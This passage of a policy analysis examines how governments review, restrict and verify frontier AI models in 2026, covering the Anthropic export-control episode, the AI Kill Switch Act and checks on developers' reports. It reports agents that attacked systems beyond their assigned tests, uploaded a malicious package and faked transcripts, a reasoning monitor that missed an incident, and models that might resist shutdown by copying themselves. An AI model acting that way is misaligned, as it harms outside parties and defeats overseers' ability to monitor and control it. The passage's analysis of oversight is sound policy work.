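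The September accord added promises of self-policing but no explanation of how they fit with the June framework. Crowell & Moring describe the accord as an apparent move away from government scrutiny before release. A developer preparing a model in December therefore had to deal with both the voluntary review and the voluntary accord, even if it had never read the review's terms or signed the accord.

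Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tests classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. The government could also publish its deadlines, the options open to officials and how to appeal, since none of this would help anyone cheat.

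### What government tests have found

The most informative public results have come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In September 2026, it reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In a simulated network, the model sometimes attacked a software supplier outside its assignment to reach its target, without being asked to. It did this much more often than an earlier OpenAI model.

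This evidence is valuable because it came from a public body with no product to sell and concerns the same kind of behaviour as the Hugging Face breach. The comparison with an older model also suggests that the problem was getting worse as abilities grew. But the institute tested the model in a simulation, without safeguards that ordinary users would face, so the result does not measure how often the released product would attack anyone.

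The test result also does not show why the model behaved as it did. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for reaching a target by any route. Practice environments may have had such loose boundaries that the model never learned to respect them. Or the model may have become capable of an attack that earlier models would also have tried if they could. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and officials would need checkpoints, scored answers and records of the practice environments to tell them apart. With only the test result, a licensing authority could reasonably delay the model or restrict its tools, but it could not say how the developer should retrain the model.

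According to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relays a report in *The Telegraph*, the US government made even this testing harder for a while by asking American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute. It had dropped the request by October. Testing before release therefore depends on which governments get access as well as on how good their tests are. The institute's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, had stopped publishing its own reports by August.

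Even a good test before release will miss problems that appear in use. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told lawmakers that such testing is important but "not enough", and recommended pairing it with reports of harm after release. Biometric Update notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports.

### The arguments over licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the best-known early case for licensing. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people from misusing a released model, and that abilities spread quickly once others can copy or steal the model. A regulator who acts only after harm may therefore be too late. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to inform officials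 about the industry, and ways to enforce the standards. Enforcement could include requiring licences to deploy the most capable models and perhaps to develop them.

Two months earlier, Sam Altman had proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. In 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. The original argument for licensing never depended on his support, but his change of mind suggests that regulators should be careful about treating a company's support for licensing as a lasting commitment.

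The events of 2026 strengthen part of the 2023 case. Agents did things their developers had not expected, and the developers sometimes took weeks to notice. But several of the worst incidents happened during tests, before any decision to release a model, so a licence that applied only at release would not have prevented them.

**Capture by incumbents.** Critics fear that large developers will shape the rules and use the cost of compliance to keep out competitors. Belfield replies that only very rich companies can afford frontier training, so a review would cost little compared with the training run. This is fairly convincing for companies that train such models from scratch, but less so for those that adapt them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies", for commercial use, a model above the threshold, which could include a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight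 model on a few rented chips. An exemption for modifications that use little computing would help, although a small amount of fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

The unpublished US framework gives incumbents a more direct advantage. Companies that attended the briefing know what officials want. Semafor reported worries in the industry that other companies may decide not to take part because they know too little. Publishing the rules would remove most of this advantage and have few drawbacks.

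**There is no agreed standard of safety.** Officials cannot fairly refuse a licence unless they can say what an acceptable model would look like. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that in June nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. The position had not improved much by December. CNA reports that the companies in the accord agreed that month to have minimum standards for their own internal controls by 31 January 2027. Kapoor says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

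Supporters can answer that standards develop through use. Hawley and Blumenthal would collect several months of test results before proposing standards, and Anderljung and colleagues put standard-setting first for the same reason. This argument supports compulsory testing now more than a power to refuse licenses. An authority could still start with a few narrow rules that most people would accept, such as barring the release of a model that repeatedly attacks systems outside its assigned task. The authority would have to specify how many attacks in how many tests count as repeated.

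The American government has weak expertise in testing models. Its testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The centre has no permanent director. The last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear will let politics influence the results. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money.

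An authority in this condition could not review several frontier models at once. The British institute's work suggests that the weakness comes from money and management, and that governments can test these models. Application fees could help fund a better authority, as they do for drug review in the United States. But fees also make an agency dependent on the companies it reviews, so they should be the same whether or not it approves the model. Even with this funding, an authority would need several years to hire and train enough people, which is a good reason to begin with few models and few rules.

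**De facto licensing.** Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Conner agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner also wrote the article listing open questions, so the two articles are not independent evidence. The agreement between Conner and Thierer is still notable because few people in Washington usually agree with both.

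For the largest developers, the review in June and July had most of the practical effects of a licence, without published criteria, a deadline or an appeal. The administration's order expressly rules out a licence, and no law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 without permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, and it waited until officials agreed to a wider release. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it still works this way.

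Secret approval also lets officials bargain with developers. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could begin with reasonable demands and later use its control over a company's revenue to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to his own party's campaign and refusing it to his opponents. Neither gives an example of this happening with a model's release. The risk comes from unlimited discretion. A licensing law could reduce it by listing the only grounds for refusal, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and by barring refusals based on a model's political opinions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write such a law, with disclosure and court review.

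American courts might insist on limits like these anyway, because some of what a developer publishes, and much of what people write with a model, is probably protected speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proving that the film is not protected speech. Judges might treat a model's ability to attack a power grid differently from a film. But if they applied the same rule, the government would have to bear part of the burden of proof that licensing puts on the developer.

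## Ordering a model changed, restricted or withdrawn

A government without a licensing law can still act against a model that is already on sale. It can limit who may use the model, suspend or recall it, ban models of that type, or require the developer to add a feature. Courts can also make the developer pay for harm the model has caused. Officials can take most of these steps without knowing how the developer trained the model, and may learn nothing about the training by taking them.

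| Measure | What the authority must know first | What it learns by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Required feature, such as a shutdown control | That developers can build it, and how to test it | Whether the feature works |
| Limit on users or uses | Who poses the risk, and whether the developer can tell users apart | How well the developer knows its customers |
| Suspension | That the danger is serious and may be immediate | Who depended on the model, but little about the cause |
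| Recall or withdrawal | That a milder measure would not be enough, and who holds copies | How many copies it cannot reach |
| Ban on a class of models | How to recognise such a model, ideally before anyone builds it | Very little, because lawful developers stop building them |
| Liability after harm | What happened, and whether the developer's conduct caused it | Possibly a great deal about training, if the court orders the company to hand over records |

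A recall is a permanent suspension if the developer runs every copy of the model on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot remove the copies people have downloaded, which limits the European Commission's power to recall a model under the AI Act.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 to a restricted group without some of those safeguards.

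Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and had no end date. National Law Review describes it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

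Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that requires one company to get an export licence it would not otherwise need. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out his two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

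Both grounds were open to challenge. As Mayer Brown points out, the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, which probably left the court with little to decide, so the same dispute could arise again if the department sends another letter.

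Anthropic shut down both models for all customers. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company said it had no time to work out which users were foreign. Its older models stayed available, but a business whose software automatically called Fable 5 could lose service even if all its staff were American.

Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the order. Press accounts of Lutnick's letter partly confirm this. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for saying the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that he cited the risk of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (relayed in Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026).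 Both reports can be accurate if Lutnick named the danger that the regulations required him to name but gave no evidence that these models posed it.

The likely reason was a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could use one to make the model find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their technical opinion deserves some weight, although their companies may also have wanted to keep using the models.

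On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could choose its users, while the safety of Fable 5, a public model, depended on the safeguards in dispute. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

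### The government's account

Most of the public information about the order comes from Anthropic, but one official, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about it before a House committee in July. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter was sent.

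Kessler said the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. When members asked whether the bureau had done the evaluation itself, he referred them to the department's AI testing centre. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and he said they did not need to.

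His account would dispel the suspicion that one company's complaint caused the order only if a written assessment exists. The government does not appear to have published one. Officials may have tested the models before release, so the short time between launch and order does not prove that there was no assessment. Still, an official could have described its conclusion in a page without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

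Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review in President Trump's June order. This remark makes the review much less voluntary and implies that the bureau might send another letter to make a developer cooperate, whether or not its model was dangerous. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

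### What a few questions could have settled

Commerce needed to know quite little about how Anthropic had trained the models, because the alleged problem was a way around the safeguards. Officials could have put these questions to Anthropic:

1. Does the jailbreak work on the version now in use, and how often?
2. What can the model do after the jailbreak that other public models cannot?
3. Do the usage logs show anyone using it since launch?
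4. Can you block foreign nationals without shutting out everyone else, and how long would that take?
5. Can you change a filter to stop the jailbreak, and by when?

Anthropic could probably have answered the fourth question within an hour. Officials would have learned that an order about foreigners would also cut off Americans, including companies using the models to find flaws in their own software. Commerce instead learned this by issuing the order. The second question would have taken longer to answer, perhaps a day or two of running several models on the same software, but it was the main point of disagreement between the government and the company.

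The Commerce Department had no time for a formal demand like the FTC's, which gave companies 45 days to answer questions about pricing, but it probably had time for a request with a 24-hour deadline. The two sides were able to talk, since by 15 June an official had told Reuters that senior technical staff from Anthropic had met Commerce officials. The reports do not establish what the department asked, or whether it asked before sending the letter.

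Waiting even a day can be dangerous, so it may be right to suspend a model first and ask questions while it is offline. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the warning is correct, a dangerous model would do harm worth *H* for each day it stayed available, and a shutdown costs customers *C* a day. Officials should suspend the model while they wait for answers if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the harm would be $200 million a day and the shutdown costs $10 million a day, the shutdown is justified when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 5%. A vague but credible warning could therefore justify a suspension for a day or two, but hardly for 18 days, because a few days of testing should give officials a much better estimate of *p*. Commerce may have had good reasons for the longer suspension, such as waiting for stronger safeguards, but it has not explained them publicly.

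### A shutdown control required in advance

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would make developers prepare for such an order in advance. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for computing. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would require the developers of these systems to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

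The department would also have to consider milder steps, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities and moving customers to an earlier version. Controls like these might have let Commerce respond better in June by asking Anthropic to suspend accounts that tried the jailbreak, although the bill would not have helped the company identify foreigners.

After a "covered incident", the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system ran), notify its users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would be treated as refused.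 The developer could also go to a federal appeals court.

The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, which even a large company would take seriously. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is more than a third of its daily revenue.

The duty to preserve evidence is useful because a company in a hurry might retrain or delete a faulty model. But the duty does not mention reward models or scored answers. The bill would let officials subpoena those records separately, and they should do so immediately.

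The definition of a covered incident is the bill's main weakness. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, pursuing an unintended goal, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has exploited would probably not qualify, so the bill would not have authorised the order against Fable 5.

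The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify either, even though the sponsors introduced the bill the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents were involved. The definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out. A regulator could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test. The sponsors could settle this by limiting the exclusion to actions whose effects stay inside the test environment.

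The bill may also miss new models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, and its developer would escape the law. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, but Congress would do better to refer to the company's total AI revenue. A developer that used a model only internally would also have a good argument that it was not covered, because the bill applies only to companies that make the technology available to others.

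Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the more basic concern that capable models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. A control that cuts power to the developer's servers does not need the model's cooperation, but it would not stop a copy running on someone else's machine. Regular drills would show whether the control works in normal conditions, though they would be weaker evidence of how a model that recognised the drill would respond to a real shutdown.

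### State lawsuits and court discovery

At least ten states have sued OpenAI, though news reports give the number as eight or nine. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, bringing the total to nine. California sued in November.

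The October complaints mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious dangers, especially to children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence and gave harmful medical advice, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. They mention the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI has replied that no system is perfect and that it is improving its protections for young users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

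The attorneys general could use ordinary consumer law without waiting for new rules on AI. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not even received a committee vote. But consumer law leads the states, like the FTC, to focus on what OpenAI told the public.

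Lawsuits can reveal far more about training than Lutnick's letter did. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over evidence, a state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. It can ask only for material relevant to its claims. The October complaints make post-training relevant because they allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent on its models. To prove this, the states could ask for raters' guidelines, examples of answers that reward models scored highly, and any records showing that the company rewarded longer conversations. Iowa's claim also gives it a reason to ask for records of agent tests.

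The public may never see this evidence. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential during a case, and a settlement can end the case before trial. Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with most of those states. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the states should insist on keeping the training records and sharing them with other regulators, because nobody would learn how to prevent the next fault from a payment alone.

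State officials had begun collecting information before October. A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, dates the coalition's subpoena to 12 June, coincidentally the same day as the letter to Anthropic. One attorney general normally leads such an investigation and sends a single subpoena, so that all the states work from the same documents. The October complaints rely at least partly on OpenAI's admissions and on whistleblowers, and it is unclear how much the subpoena contributed.

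Some states also want the courts to restrict OpenAI's work. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked on 28 September for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Arkansas wants a halt to "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Halting tests could backfire, because testing is how developers discover that a model will attack other systems. A safer order would forbid tests that connect agents to the internet and allow tests in sealed environments.

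Arkansas also wants $10,000 for each violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it treated each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the penalty would be $1 billion, but if it counted each misleading advertisement instead, the total could be trivial for OpenAI.

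Court cases are slow. Florida and OpenAI spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case, until a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the September request as undecided. By contrast, Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic within the first month of Florida's case.

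Private lawsuits can be harder still, because the plaintiff usually has to prove that the product or the company's conduct caused a particular injury. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and relatives of the victims are suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role. In November, the company asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims as having no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs may never see the training records that would help them explain the chatbot's behaviour. Liability can still encourage other developers to be careful, but only if they expect such claims to succeed.

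### Banning a class of models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives their definition, which includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans.

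A ban makes sense if a single mistake could do damage that no later recall or lawsuit would repair. It also does not depend on officials being able to control a dangerous model once it exists. But this ban would require more knowledge than any other measure in the table. Models already outperform most people at some mental tasks and fail at others, so officials would need to decide which tasks count and how well a model must do them to fall under the ban. They would also have to predict a model's abilities before training, or inspect training runs closely enough to stop one in time.

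A developer close to the limit would have a strong incentive to understate what its model can do, and ordinary tests can miss hidden abilities, so the authority would need checkpoints and the right to fine-tune the model. A ban on a narrower, more measurable activity, such as letting a model start its own training runs without human approval, would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could check permissions and logs instead of judging whether the model was superintelligent.

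### Speed against fairness

Supporters of direct orders can point out that Anthropic took two models offline as soon as it was ordered to, and nobody had to understand their training first. An investigation might have taken months, and a lawsuit probably longer. Speed would matter a great deal if a model were helping someone attack a hospital or a power company.

Critics can point to the same order as evidence that such a power is arbitrary and blunt. Lutnick restricted one developer's models by private letter, which led to a shutdown for people he had not meant to restrict. The order did little for national security if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws. If it was wrong, the government could have published enough of its findings to reassure customers and other developers. Neither the company's account nor Kessler's testimony is enough to establish whether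 Anthropic was right.

The episode supports letting officials suspend a model quickly, but not the way Commerce used that power. Officials can suspend a model without knowing why it is dangerous, but they usually need to know the cause before they can safely allow it back. For a jailbreak, testing the new safeguards may be enough. For agents that attack outside systems without being told to, officials would also need to learn whether training had rewarded the behaviour, because otherwise the developer could train the same fault into the next model.

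The Kill Switch Act has better protections against arbitrary use, including published thresholds and a right to appeal, but its emergency power probably would not have covered the jailbreak and might not have covered Hugging Face. Congress could widen that power to cover credible risks and make each order expire after seven days unless officials state their evidence in writing. Seven days would allow time for an appeal under the bill's timetable and for a developer to answer the five questions Commerce should have asked Anthropic.

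## Checking whether a developer's answers are true and complete

Good questions are of little use if officials cannot tell whether the answers are true. A developer may lie, answer too narrowly, or not know the truth. A heavy fine may deter lying, but it won't help when a company mistakenly believes it has had no incidents.

A developer can answer a narrow question accurately and still leave out relevant incidents. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. If a regulator had asked only how many companies the agents had broken into, OpenAI could have answered accurately without mentioning any site that no company ran.

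### When the developer does not know

In June 2026, Anthropic could honestly have told an official that its models had never broken into real systems during tests, but the answer would have been false. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it found out. It began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April.

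Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It believed this, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks either.

The July count was also too low. In September, Anthropic reported that its own search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Staff found the transcripts only while gathering material for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

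It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Researchers had edited the transcript of one model, Mythos 5, to make it clearer that its surroundings were real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also searched the company's training for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. An official who asked why the attacks happened would therefore have received different answers in July and September, both honest, and neither would have identified a fault in training.

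Virkkunen said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, her remark was not only about OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR (2026) gave a good example in August of how an organization can report honestly that it has found nothing. It wrote that it had done an initial scan of its own tests, currently had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them, and would publish a more detailed update soon. Developers could answer regulators in the same form.

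### How many records an inspector would have to read

An inspector could check a developer's "none" by reading a random sample of its test runs. If *K* of the developer's *N* runs contain a problem and the inspector reads *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one problem run is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

The table uses the figures from Anthropic's July review, with *N* = 141,006 and *K* = 6.

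| Runs in the sample | Chance of including at least one problem run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 13% |

The last column is so low because two of the three incidents left only one run each. An inspector who read 55,000 runs would probably learn that "none" was wrong, but would probably still undercount the incidents.

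The calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to be sampled, that exactly six of the 141,006 runs are problem runs, and that the inspector recognises a problem run when reading it. The last assumption is optimistic, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the inspector recognised only half of the problem runs in the sample, a 95% chance of finding one would require sampling about 111,000 runs.

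The formula also cannot account for records the developer leaves out. The January run was apparently not among the 141,006, so an inspector could have read all of them without finding it. Before taking a sample, an inspector should ask for a list of every test the company ran and compare it with independent records, such as the company's computing bills or its contracts with test providers.

Targeted search is much more efficient, because problem runs usually share some feature that harmless runs lack. Suppose a search for connections to public internet addresses narrowed the 141,006 runs to 2,000, including all six problem runs. Reading a random half of those 2,000 would give a 98% chance of finding at least one problem run, and reading them all would find all six. Anthropic's wider search worked this way. Software flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (about 2%) for signs of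 internet access. Claude then reviewed all of them, which people could not have done in a reasonable time.

Automated search can miss problems too. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Network logs avoid this weakness because they record a connection regardless of the model's reasoning. An inspector can also test a search by secretly adding transcripts with known problems and counting how many the search finds. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but the company already knew what they looked like.

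### Comparing answers with records and earlier statements

The easiest check is to compare the answer with records that the company created for another purpose, such as network logs, contracts and messages to customers. Other organisations may also hold useful records. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. PyPI's records might not have shown that the package came from Anthropic, but an inspector could have matched the time and name of the upload with the company's logs.

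METR has made this kind of comparison with Anthropic's risk reports. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data, interviewed employees, and read both the public and private versions of the August report. They concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. An Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of the findings but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. Readers could not have discovered the understatement from the public report alone, so a regulator would have needed the private version.

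An inspector should also check whether the evidence supports the claim, because even accurate evidence can fail to justify a conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

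Comparison works less well when the company can prepare the evidence for the inspection. For example, the company could replace some of the model's answers, and inspectors would find this hard to detect from the answers alone.

### Penalties, sworn testimony and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million, as Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. If officials have a probability *q* of discovering a lie, a company that considers only money will lie when:

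gain from lying > *q* × penalty

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost from a $1 million penalty is only $100,000. At the same odds, its expected cost from the European Commission's maximum fine for a misleading answer would be $60 million. Individuals also have more to fear from American criminal law than the company has from SB 53, because anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about a material fact can go to prison for up to five years.

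None of these penalties should punish an honest mistake. SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably have protected an answer of "none" from Anthropic in June. The Commission can fine a company for negligence, so it could fine one that answered "none" without looking. The Commission's rule is better for cases where a company didn't know the true answer, provided companies can correct an earlier answer without penalty.

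Sworn testimony costs more than a written answer because officials have to prepare for it and companies send lawyers, but it helps officials find out how a company reached its answer. FTC staff can already compel testimony from developers. They could ask a witness to say who checked that test machines were cut off from the internet, when and how. In June, an Anthropic executive could have sworn truthfully that the company knew of no break-ins. An engineer asked about the internet connection might have had to admit that nobody had tested it properly, which would have shown officials where to look. The oath makes lying riskier, but a witness can still be wrong or forget.

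Whistleblowers can tell officials about problems they did not know to ask about. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Contractors who rate answers or build practice environments do not have the same protection, although they may know a great deal about what training rewards. An employee who discovered that the company had lied to the FTC could also rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to the government about violations of federal law.

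Protection may not be enough to persuade someone to risk a career. Rahman recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill to do the same for illegal exports of AI chips. For a $1 million penalty under SB 53, the reward would be at most $300,000, which could be much less than an engineer's shares in the company are worth. Rewards would work better alongside larger penalties, but they would not help with a problem nobody at the company has noticed.

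### Checkpoints and file fingerprints

A developer can hardly prove what a model did or learned a year ago if it has deleted the model. Anthropic was able to correct its July explanation because it still had the models and could rerun them from chosen points in the transcripts. A retention rule should therefore cover checkpoints from each stage of training, reward models, graders' instructions and test logs.

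Storing checkpoints is cheap compared with training. A checkpoint of a model with 1 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At about $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 100 checkpoints would cost $4,000 a month. The complete training state takes several times as much space, but storing it would still be a trivial expense for a frontier developer. Security is a stronger objection than cost, since every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Encryption and offline storage would reduce that risk.

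Officials can check that nobody has altered these files by collecting their fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The developer would send the regulator a fingerprint of each checkpoint, dataset and log soon after creating the file. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the file's contents. If a dispute arose later, officials could ask for the file, recalculate its fingerprint and compare the result with the one they received earlier.

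A match shows only that the file has not changed since the developer submitted the fingerprint. The file could have been false from the start, like the transcripts that OpenAI's agents faked during the Hugging Face breach. The developer could also have fingerprinted a harmless dataset and trained the model on a different one.

### Proving that a model came from a declared training run

Researchers have developed methods to detect that last kind of deception. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In simplified form, it works as follows:

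1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and other random choices. This prevents it from picking a convenient starting point afterwards.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and records the data it used between them, in order. It fingerprints both.
3. After training, the developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier checks the fingerprints and confirms that the seed produces the declared starting weights.
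4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data the developer says it had just used better than similar text it had not yet seen. If it does not, the developer probably used different data.
5. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training in each one and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

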